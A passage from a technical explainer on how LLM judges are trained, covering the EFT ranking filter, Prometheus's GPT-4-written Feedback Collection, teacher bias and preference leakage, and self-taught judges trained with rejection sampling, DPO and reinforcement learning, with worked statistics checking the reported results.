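Finally, they went back to the original Llama 2 and tuned it on the 3,200 ordinary examples and the 1,630 judgements together. The new judge therefore learned to grade from a model much like itself. It could still improve on that model because the judgements it was trained on all agreed with human rankings.

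Dropping some of the 4s matters because, if most SFT targets end in 4, the model can reduce its loss by making 4 likely regardless of the response. Suppose 500 of 1,000 examples have a score of 4. Removing 300 of them cuts the share of 4s from 50% to 29%, so predicting 4 regardless of the response reduces the loss by less. But the judge will also learn to give fewer 4s, even though the quality of the responses hasn't changed. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many examples they dropped or how the remaining scores were distributed.

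### What the filter can and cannot catch

There are *k*! ways to order *k* responses. If a model's scores are random and contain no ties, the chance that they match the human order is

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{k!}$$

Random scores therefore pass half the time with two responses, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. If the model judges half of the prompts perfectly and guesses on the rest, one in three passing judgements will be guesses with two responses per prompt, one in seven with three, and one in 25 with four, so prompts with only two responses produce the least reliable training examples.

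These figures assume one attempt per prompt. If a developer lets the model try ten times on a prompt with three responses, random scores have an 84% chance of matching the human order at least once. Yuan and colleagues do not mention repeated attempts, but adding them to get more data will weaken the filter.

Even a judgement that passes honestly has met only one condition. Suppose the humans ranked A over B over C:

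| Scores for A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | Passes |
| 3, 2, 1 | Passes |
| 5, 1, 0 | Passes |
| 4, 4, 2 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 4, 5, 3 | Fails |

The scores in the first two rows differ by two points for every response, and the filter accepts both sets. If the model consistently scores too high, the filter will not correct it, and the new judge will learn to do the same. The filter does not check the spacing of the scores either, as the third row shows. Yuan and colleagues do not say how they treated ties. This matters for a model that tends to give 4s, because if a tie counts as agreement, a model that gives every response a 4 passes every time.

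Nothing checks whether the rationale is correct. In the tomato example from the first section, the judge could wrongly attribute the yellow leaves to frost and still give a 3. If the scores for that question's responses matched the human ranking, the false explanation would become a training target.

The rankers' criteria also differ somewhat from the rubric's. Open Assistant's guidelines rank an answer that admits ignorance above one that is factually wrong. The additive rubric has no explicit criterion for accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer might get three or four points and an honest "I don't know" none. A model that applied the rubric literally would then fail the filter. The filter therefore favours prompts where the rubric and the volunteers agree, along with some where the model departed from the rubric.

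### How much the examples helped

Yuan and colleagues compared the model tuned only on the 3,200 ordinary examples with the one that also had EFT examples. They used the test prompts from Open Assistant:

| Measure | Without EFT | With EFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| Exact match of the full ordering | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 |
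| Responses scored 5 that humans ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% |

Every measure improved, but only pairwise accuracy improved by much. The gain in exact match is about six prompts out of 190, which could easily be chance. With 2.85 responses per prompt, about 35% of all responses are ranked first, so a judge that gave 5s at random would score about 35% on the last row. The trained judge does only slightly better, which is unsurprising because the filter didn't check what a 5 should mean.

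The accuracy and the tau are hard to reconcile. If Yuan and colleagues computed both on the same pairs, with no ties, an accuracy of 78.7% would imply a tau of 2 × 0.787 − 1, or 0.57, but they report 0.253. They do not say how they treat ties, but ties were evidently common, because the trained judge got the full order right on only 13.1% of these prompts, and random guessing would get at least 21% if there were no ties.

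Counting ties as errors does not explain the gap. An accuracy of 78.7% would then leave at most 21.3% of pairs reversed, and tau-a would still be at least 0.57. Another possibility is that the accuracy leaves out tied pairs while tau includes them. If the judge gives different scores on a share *d* of the pairs, then

$$\tau_a=d\,(2\,\text{acc}_{\text{decided}}-1)$$

The reported figures would fit if the judge tied on 23% of the pairs before EFT and on 56% afterwards. In that case, the trained judge gave different scores to the two responses in fewer pairs, but ranked those pairs correctly more often. These shares are a reconstruction, and other ways of computing tau, such as averaging it over prompts, would give different ones. Until someone recomputes the results under a stated rule, the 13.6-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how much better the judge became at ranking.

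The extra training did not make the model worse at answering users. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 256 prompts, and the model with EFT won 30.5% of the time, lost 30.9%, and tied the rest. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the grading examples are so unlike ordinary requests that the two kinds of training barely interfere. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 50.7% to 60.3%. They don't explain this gain, but practice at writing out reasons before giving a number may have helped.

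### The choice of prompt

The prompt made a larger difference than the training examples. Without evaluation fine-tuning, switching from the additive rubric to the older multiple-choice prompt cut pairwise accuracy from 65.1% to 26.6%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the multiple-choice prompt not breaking the judgment into smaller questions.

That may explain why the scores were noisy, but noise alone would bring the correlations to about zero. With the multiple-choice prompt, Spearman's correlation was −0.18 and Kendall's tau was −0.16, and ties cannot explain negative values either. The model reversed the human order more often than it reproduced it. Only 23.5% of the responses it scored 5 were the humans' first choice, compared with the 35% expected from chance.

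The wording of the options may partly explain the difference. The prompt came from a project that built training data from web pages, and its lowest option covers answers that draw on personal experience or look like forum posts. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant answers, and some of the best may have fit that description. Yuan and colleagues did not test this. Both prompts asked for a short rationale before the score, so a missing rationale does not explain the difference. But the prompts differ in both wording and format, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

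*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) offers some independent support for the additive format. To find educational web pages for training language models, its team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They tried several prompt formats, and one modelled on Yuan and colleagues' additive scale worked best, which they too credit to its step-by-step scoring. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the advantage on a newer model is unclear.

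### Using the recipe on other models

Llama 2 had not been trained on grading examples before EFT, so it had plenty of room to improve. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the same dataset to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model that already followed instructions well, with mixed results. Each judge scored responses eleven times and averaged the scores, partly because the five-point scale produced many ties. On about 170 response pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked, agreement with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 51.5% after EFT, with ties earning half credit. The drop is about eight pairs and may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain.

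In a second test, each judge scored seven responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the judge's highest-rated response with its lowest-rated one. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.8% to 61.7%, or from 61.0% to 73.5% excluding ties. Because each judge's scores determined which responses were compared, this test measures how well a judge identifies the best and worst responses. Self-rewarding training also pairs the highest- and lowest-rated responses, so the gain is useful there even if the judge is no better at ranking ordinary pairs.

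Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the recipe for *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* because they could not find open code or data. They used a later release of Open Assistant, arranged as pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored both responses, and they kept both judgements if the preferred response scored higher. This produced 2,000 examples. With only two responses per prompt, a random order passes this check half the time, although a stronger model presumably guesses less often.

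They tuned two versions of Mistral-7B on these judgements and then put both through self-rewarding training. On part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the resulting judges were right on only about 50% and 60% of the pairs, even with ties left out, when guessing would get 50%. These models were a tenth of the size of Yuan and colleagues', and the test was different, so the result does not contradict the 78.7%. It does show that training on examples that pass the ranking filter is not enough to make a small model a reliable judge of unfamiliar responses. Yuan and colleagues' test could not have revealed this problem, because its prompts, responses and rankings came from the same source as the training data. People also wrote nearly all of those responses, whereas a judge in self-rewarding training has to grade text written by a model. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the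 same mismatch had weakened the conventional reward models they trained on Open Assistant.

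## How does a stronger model write the training data?

The ranking filter gave Yuan and colleagues only 1,630 training examples, and it could not check whether a response that scored 3 deserved a 3. Many developers instead use a form of *distillation*, in which a stronger language model, the *teacher*, writes the judgements and a smaller judge is trained to reproduce them. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Feedback Collection, which Kim and colleagues built in 2023 to train Prometheus. Their teacher, GPT-4, wrote almost everything in it, including the responses that Prometheus learned to grade.

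### From 50 rubrics to 100,000 judgements

Kim and colleagues started by writing 50 rubrics themselves. Each rubric has one criterion, such as whether a non-expert could understand the response, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. They then showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics at a time and asked it to invent another. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics so that the judge would not depend on particular wordings. Ten rounds produced 1,000 rubrics.

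Next, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, or 20,000 in total, because a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is useless for a maths problem. In the same step, it wrote a reference answer for each instruction that would earn a score of 5.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote five more responses to each instruction, one per score, and a rationale for each response. The prompt specified the score that the response should get. This gave 100,000 examples, 20,000 at each score. In early experiments, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 generate all the parts at once, but the responses meant for different scores came out too similar.

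Including an equal number of responses for each score keeps the judge from learning that one score is a safe guess. Existing data is rarely this balanced. Kim and colleagues prepared a comparison dataset from FLASK, a collection of graded responses from 15 models, but so many of the scores were 5s that balancing them cut the dataset from 67,500 responses to 30,000.

Kim and colleagues also kept response length similar across scores. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer responses, and if GPT-4 had written long responses for a score of 5 and short ones for a score of 1, the new judge could have predicted the score from length alone. They therefore prompted GPT-4 to write the same number of sentences as in the reference answer, and most responses are close to 200 tokens whatever their score. This removes length as a cue in the training data, but they did not test the judge on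 responses padded to look better.

With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself. The target text has a fixed marker, "[RESULT]", between the rationale and the score. Kim and colleagues found that a phrase like this was needed to stop the trained model's output from degenerating. The marker also lets a program find the score easily.

### Choosing the score before the response exists

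In the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 starts with a score and writes a response to fit it, whereas a grader normally reads a response and then decides on a score. No later step checks that a response written to fit a score of 2 deserves that score.

Kim and colleagues built the accompanying test set, Feedback Bench, in the same way, basing half of its instructions on the training rubrics and half on 50 new ones. When GPT-4 graded these responses in the normal way, its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the scores it had been aiming for. Either GPT-4 often missed the intended quality when writing, or it misjudged the responses when grading, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

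The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.86 on the same test, well above its teacher. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and the training data. Prometheus may have learned what GPT-4 does when asked to write a mediocre answer, such as leaving out one obvious element. That would be of little use for grading answers that were meant to be good.

The other tests support this explanation. In Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, various chatbots wrote the responses without a target score, and the reference ratings are GPT-4's ordinary grades. The last column shows how well GPT-4 agrees with those ratings when it grades the responses again.

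| Test | Llama 2 13B, untrained | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4, grading again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| MT Bench | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| FLASK | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Training clearly helped on all four tests, but Prometheus agrees with GPT-4 far less on real responses than on Feedback Bench. Kim and colleagues suspect this is partly because the instructions in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, while those in the other tests are short.

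Part of the drop could also be statistical. If a judge's score is the reference rating plus random error, then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the reference ratings and ε² is the variance of the errors. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2, so a correlation of 0.86 implies an error variance of about 0.70. On a test where most responses are similar in quality and the variance is only 0.64, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.69. To bring it down to 0.47, the variance would have to be about 0.2, with nearly all the responses at one or two neighbouring scores. A narrower spread is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

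### The comparison with human graders

Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus with people. Crowd workers scored 45 responses, each with its own rubric, and the correlation with their scores was 0.897 for Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which makes its sampling error roughly normal:

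$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.897 and *n* = 45, *z* is 1.457 and its standard error is 0.154. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, which converts back to correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. GPT-4's 0.882 is well inside that range, so the study does not show that either judge is better.

The 45 items also left out mathematics and coding, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. In one of their own examples, a C++ program was supposed to count how often a given word appears in a file, but a bug made it count every word. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus gave it a 5, with feedback that it worked correctly.

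In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 2,000 FLASK responses that people had scored. A later version of GPT-4 correlated clearly better with the human scores (0.679) than the original Prometheus 13B did (0.449). GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did badly on the 45 items, got 0.450, about the same as Prometheus.

### What the rubric and the reference answer add

To find out which parts of the training data mattered, Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus with one part missing at a time. Taking out the rationales also hurt, but the inputs had clear effects of their own:

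| Training data | Feedback Bench, training rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the rubric makes little difference when the test uses rubrics from training. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit a rubric, so a model that has seen the rubrics in training can probably guess the criterion from the instruction. When the test uses new rubrics, removing them lowers the correlation by 0.10.

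Leaving out the reference answer causes the largest drop on Feedback Bench, 0.22, which is twice the drop on Vicuna Bench. GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the responses in Feedback Bench, following instructions for each. Responses closer to the reference are likely to have a higher intended score, so resemblance may be a better guide to the score there than on other tests. Kim and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they take the result as support for including a reference answer.

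### Merging two judges into one

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus 2 to both score single responses and compare pairs. They made the pairs from the Feedback Collection, which has five responses to each of 20,000 instructions. Five responses form ten pairs, so this gave 200,000 comparisons, and the response with the higher intended score won each one. They then told GPT-4 which response in each pair was better and asked it to write a rationale, so the verdict again came before the reasoning.

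Training one model on both datasets did not work well. On three pointwise tests, Mistral-7B had an average correlation with GPT-4 of 0.539 after training on single responses only, and 0.485 after training on both kinds of data. Kim and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the model separately, one on each dataset, and combined their weights. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

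$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{pointwise}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairwise}}$$

Pointwise scoring was best with α at 0.5, an equal mix. A variant that first discards a random part of what each copy has learned did slightly better overall, and the merged 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.624 on the same tests. The paper gives two figures for this model on FLASK, and with the lower one the average is 0.610, still well above 0.539. With the larger Mixtral model, the average was 0.625 for pointwise training, 0.595 for joint training and 0.670 for merging.

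Averaging any two models can smooth out their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues also merged two pointwise judges that differed only in their random seed. The merged judge scored 0.517, slightly worse than one judge alone. The benefit must therefore come from combining the two kinds of training, though Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain it.

When given a reference answer, the larger Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK responses, about halfway between the original Prometheus and GPT-4. Without a reference answer, its correlation drops to 0.411, while Mixtral without the evaluation training drops only from 0.386 to 0.377. Training on data that always includes a reference answer seems to teach the judge to rely on it. At least on FLASK, the training would help little when there are no reference answers.

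### Grading responses that already exist

The teacher can also grade responses that other models have written. PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained on this kind of data in 2023. The responses contain mistakes that models really make, and the teacher reads each response before scoring it. But the developer can't choose how many responses get each score.

If people have already scored the responses, the teacher only has to supply the reasoning. For SedarEval, Fan and colleagues had human scores without explanations. They asked GPT-4 to reason about each response and then score it, and kept the reasoning only if the score matched the human one. This is stricter than the ranking filter, because a teacher that scores everything a point too high fails every time. It probably also removes many of the responses that are hardest to score, since GPT-4 and people are most likely to disagree on those. Fan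 and colleagues collected the responses from about a dozen models, partly because responses from a single model can differ from those the judge will score in use.

In most recent projects, the teacher grades responses that have already been written. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long videos, trains a very small judge with 0.8 billion parameters. A language model writes the practice responses, as in the Feedback Collection, and a GPT model rates them for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and clarity.

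In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) hide the right verdict from the teacher. They argue that a rationale written to justify a known verdict may draw on information that the judge won't have when it is used. They start from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric from the instruction alone, then grades each response without seeing the other or knowing which is preferred. Both judgements go into the training data only if the preferred response scored higher.

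Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 (73%) passed. In about three-quarters of the failures, the teacher ranked the two responses in the opposite order to the preference label, and most of the rest were ties. So when the teacher gave the two responses different scores, it agreed with the label 79% of the time. Some of the rejected judgements may have been right, since preference labels contain mistakes.

The rubrics separate strict requirements, which score 0 or 1, from matters of quality, which score 0 to 100. If a response meets *m* requirements and its average quality score is *q̄*, the total is

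$$S=m+\frac{\bar{q}}{101}$$

The quality part of the score is always less than 1, so it only decides between responses that meet the same number of requirements. The judge can also run short programs to check requirements. In one example, a response had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. The judge counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. Another judge without this tool chose the wrong response every time.

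The trained judge, which has four billion parameters, averaged 68.1% on a set of preference tests, up from 57.0% before training. The teacher averaged 71.7% with a single judgement. When the judge graded each response five times and averaged the scores, it reached 73.5%. These figures show that the training worked, but not how much of the gain came from hiding the preference.

### Biases that pass from teacher to judge

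A judge that learns from GPT-4 can also learn GPT-4's biases, including its tendency to favour its own answers. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Mistral-7B model as a pairwise judge on judgements from different teachers, then tested it on pairs from OffsetBias. In these pairs, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately bad response, for example one that goes off topic, and another model wrote the better one, so a judge that favours GPT-4's style will often choose wrongly.

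| Teacher | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 36.0% |

The untrained model already does worse than guessing on OffsetBias because the response pairs are designed to mislead. Training it on GPT-4's judgements lowered its accuracy there by 14 points, even though its agreement with people on ordinary pairs rose. Training on judgements from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, worked as well on ordinary pairs without the extra bias. But GPT-4 wrote all the bad responses in OffsetBias, so the test can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's style from a general preference for polished but wrong answers.

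Some of the bias comes from the rationales. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, so the two training sets differed only in their rationales. The judge that learned from GPT-4 still did worse, by 5.0 points with one training dataset and 7.3 with another. Before this filtering, the gaps had been 8.7 and 6.1 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts also contribute because the gap was wider before filtering, but this was true of only the first dataset, so the evidence about the verdicts is mixed.

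Adding a second model reduced the bias. It helped filter out doubtful verdicts, checked both responses for serious flaws, and rewrote GPT-4's rationales to account for those flaws. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, accuracy on OffsetBias rose to 39.1%, compared with 33.5% from rewriting the rationales alone and 27.4% from filtering the verdicts alone.

A judge can also favour models that learned from it or from the same source. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used those three as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own student. With Mistral-7B as the small model, the average bias was 23.6%, about what would result if each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%. There was almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama. These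 judges had no special training, but Li and colleagues count a judge trained on another model's output as a related case. A judge distilled from GPT-4 could therefore favour a model that also learned from GPT-4 over one that did not.

Training on a model's judgements can also narrow the range of scores. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a Llama model on reviews of papers from a machine-learning conference, used it to write new reviews, and then trained further versions on different mixtures of official and generated reviews. The version trained only on official reviews gave 20.1% of papers a 3 and 33.4% a 6. The version trained only on generated reviews gave 11.2% a 3 and 40.0% a 6. The teacher was the model's own predecessor rather than a stronger model, so the effect may differ in ordinary distillation. Choosing equal numbers of each score,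 as in the Feedback Collection, would counter this narrowing but would not make the individual scores more accurate.

Using several teachers can reduce dependence on any single model's habits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each response independently, and the median score on each criterion becomes the reference rating. RL then rewards the judge for matching those ratings and producing valid output. The judge never copies a teacher's rationale, so it can't pick up bias from one, but the median will still include any bias that most of the teachers share.

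## How can a judge be trained on its own rationales when only the right verdict is known?

A judge trained on a stronger model's rationales can pick up that model's biases. It can instead write its own rationales and train on the ones that end in the right verdict. This requires a label for each example, giving either the better of two responses or the score a response deserves. A program compares the judge's verdict with the label, so nobody has to write or read rationales. Yuan and colleagues' ranking filter used human rankings as labels, and later methods use labels that need no human raters. Most of these labels cover pairs, because it is much easier to make one response worse than another than to make a response that deserves exactly a 3.

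### Labels without human raters

One way to get a worse response is to answer a slightly different question. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a user's instruction, then write a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answer that as well as it could. If the user asked why the lower leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow, the new question might be why the upper leaves are curling. A good answer to that would be fluent and accurate but little help to the user. The training data present both answers as responses to the original question and label the first as better.

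Asking a model for a bad answer is simpler but worked less well, possibly because deliberate mistakes are too easy to spot. Judges trained on deliberately bad answers reached 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for those trained using altered instructions and 75.4% for the untrained model. Labels from altered instructions are sometimes wrong, though, because the ordinary answer may contain a mistake, or the new question may be so close to the old one that its answer is right for both.

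In mathematics, the final answer can be used to label which of two solutions is better. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model solve each problem several times and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not. Faulty steps sometimes lead to a correct answer, and such a solution would still be labeled as better.

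For computer programs, *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used unit tests, which are short checks that a program gives the expected output. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors, such as an extra argument or the wrong type of data, into correct calls to software tools.

### Keeping the judgements that end correctly

Wang and colleagues used their labels for rejection sampling. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each pair of responses, a model wrote 15 judgements. This model was Mixtral in the first round and the judge trained in the previous round after that. The researchers kept one judgement at random from those with the right verdict, and dropped the pair if there were none. They balanced the examples so that the first and second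 response won equally often, then fine-tuned Llama on them, starting from the original Llama in each round.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human preference labels levelled off at 87.0%. Most of the gain was on difficult chat questions (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). Accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training prompts were reasoning prompts. On MT-Bench, agreement with people barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%, so the RewardBench result probably overstates how much the judge improved in general.

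Fifteen attempts also make for a weak filter. If the judge reaches the labelled verdict with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes is

$$P(\text{keep})=1-(1-p)^N$$

If a judge agrees with a label only one time in ten, 15 attempts will produce at least one judgement that matches the label for 79% of such pairs, compared with 34% for four attempts. Training on these judgements teaches the judge to justify a wrong verdict when the label is wrong, and even when the label is right, the judge may have matched it by luck. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) adds that repeated rounds may amplify biases in the initial model.

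Xu and colleagues applied rejection sampling to far more data. They collected 2.5 million examples, about 1.4 million of them from existing datasets with human or model annotations. For much of the rest, they sampled up to 20 answers per question from 12 different models and checked them against known answers. The examples cover five tasks: choosing between two responses, finding errors in the steps of a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a single response.

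Xu and colleagues divide the examples into batches, and the current model writes four judgements for each example in a batch. They keep one correct judgement per example and fine-tune the model on these, starting with the examples it judged correctly all four times. They then use the updated model for the next batch, whereas Wang and colleagues went back to the original model. They also delete the rationale from some of the kept judgements, so that the judge can give a verdict without a rationale when speed matters.

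This produced two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. The table compares each with the model it started from:

| Test | 8B before | FARE-8B | 20B before | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3% | 55.7% | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| RM-Bench | 78.1% | 79.2% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| When2Call (use of software tools) | 59.7% | 80.3% | 61.3% | 76.7% |
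| ProcessBench (finding the wrong step in a solution) | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

The gains are largest for tool use and for finding wrong steps, and small on RM-Bench. Size still matters, since gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of the 20-billion-parameter model, got 70.3% on JudgeBench with no training as a judge. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on the output of a larger Qwen model, so it also had some training from a teacher. Rating single responses is one of the five training tasks, but none of the seven main benchmarks tests it.

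### Learning from the wrong judgements too

Rejection sampling throws away all wrong judgements, but DPO can use them by making a correct judgement more likely relative to an incorrect judgement of the same responses. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of the model's own judgements in *Self-Rationalization Improves LLM as a Fine-grained Judge*. They also used a meta-judge, a model that assesses judgements.

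*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (2024) used the approach on a larger scale. Saha and colleagues report that its 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on 680,000 preference pairs, reached 92.7% on RewardBench.

Saha and colleagues' judge, EvalPlanner, needed only about 22,000 pairs of responses for training. It first writes an evaluation plan from the instruction alone, then applies the plan to both responses and gives a verdict. For each pair, the model writes five plans and applies each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order. Saha and colleagues then match every correct judgement with every incorrect one that follows the same plan and has the responses in the same order.

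If *c* of the four judgements are correct, this gives *c*(4 − *c*) training pairs. That is three pairs when one or three judgements are correct, four when two are, and none when all four are right or all four are wrong. Training therefore concentrates on cases that the judge gets right only some of the time.

To measure what each step contributes, Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 mathematics problems and tested it on RewardBench:

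| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| Verdicts only, no reasoning | 86.2% |
| SFT on correct judgements | 86.8% |
| SFT, then DPO on correct and incorrect judgements | 90.5% |

Including the reasoning added only 0.6 points under SFT, but DPO added another 3.7. Writing fresh judgements partway through training also helped. With the full data, one round of DPO reached 92.5%, while two rounds reached 93.9%. In the two-round version, the judge first trained on 5,000 pairs, then wrote new judgements for the other 17,000.

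Accuracy after SFT was highest, at 86.8%, when the model could choose the form of its plan. It was 84.8% when the plan had to be a list of questions and 83.9% when it had to be a list of criteria.

The gains on harder tests were less consistent. On JudgeBench, EvalPlanner improved Llama 3.3 from 48.6% to 56.6% but Llama 3.1 only from 50.3% to 50.9%, even though the two versions scored almost the same on RewardBench.

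### Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning uses the label as a reward during training. In the pairwise version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues train the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. The judge receives no example rationales, so it learns from the reward alone what kind of reasoning leads to correct verdicts. It learned to list criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck the responses.

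Because J1 used the same synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner and started from the same Llama models, the two provide a fairly direct comparison of RL with DPO:

| Test | 8B, untrained | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | 70B, untrained | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.7% | 53.0% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
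| RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |

RL has a clear advantage over DPO with the smaller model, where EvalPlanner did slightly worse than the untrained model on three of the five tests, despite a large gain on RewardBench. With 70 billion parameters, the differences are much smaller, and EvalPlanner is marginally ahead on RewardBench. When Whitehouse and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter J1 to plan first, as EvalPlanner does, its results were about the same, so the prompt does not explain J1's lead. A more likely reason is that RL training keeps using new judgements from the current model, whereas EvalPlanner collects them only twice.

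Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which the judge earns only if it is right in both orders. On PPE's checkable questions, this raised the share of pairs that the smaller judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. The judge became more consistent across orders, but its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

RL learns nothing from examples that the judge always gets right, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Qin and colleagues show that if the judge is right with probability *p*, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

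$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Old programming problems are often too easy in this sense, so Qin and colleagues weighted each training example and adjusted the weights to improve results on a small set of newer problems with answers from stronger models. On problems with both working and faulty programs, their judge, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, picked a working one 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for random choice.

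### Scoring each response alone

The labels say only which response is better, but they can also train a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair, and the judge gives each response a score from 0 to 10 without access to the other one. If *y*₊ is the better response and *y*₋ the worse one, the reward for the two scores *s* is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x,y_+)>s(x,y_-)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

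Nobody has to decide what score either response deserves. But as with the ranking filter, only the order of the scores counts, so training does not establish what a particular score means. The reward also doesn't identify which score was wrong. If the better response gets a fair 7 and the worse one an inflated 8, neither judgement is rewarded.

On PPE's checkable questions, training raised the smaller judge's accuracy from 42.9% to 53.8%, with ties counted as errors, and cut ties from 25.1% to 9.4%. The table compares these results with those of the pairwise judge trained with the stricter reward. For the pairwise judge, the middle column shows how often the verdict changed with the order of the responses. In the last column, every pair counted in the middle column earns half credit.

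| 8B judge | Right | Tied or changed | Wrong | Right, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| Pointwise J1 | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise J1 | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |

Most of the pointwise judge's improvement comes from breaking ties. After training, it got more pairs right but also more wrong. Among the pairs to which it gave different scores, it was right on 57.3% before training and 59.4% after, so it became only slightly better at recognising the right response. On JudgeBench, the same calculation shows no improvement, with 63.3% before and 62.7% after. The reward encourages the judge to break ties, because a tie gets no reward, while a random guess between the two responses is rewarded half the time. Having fewer ties is still useful to anyone who has to pick a response.

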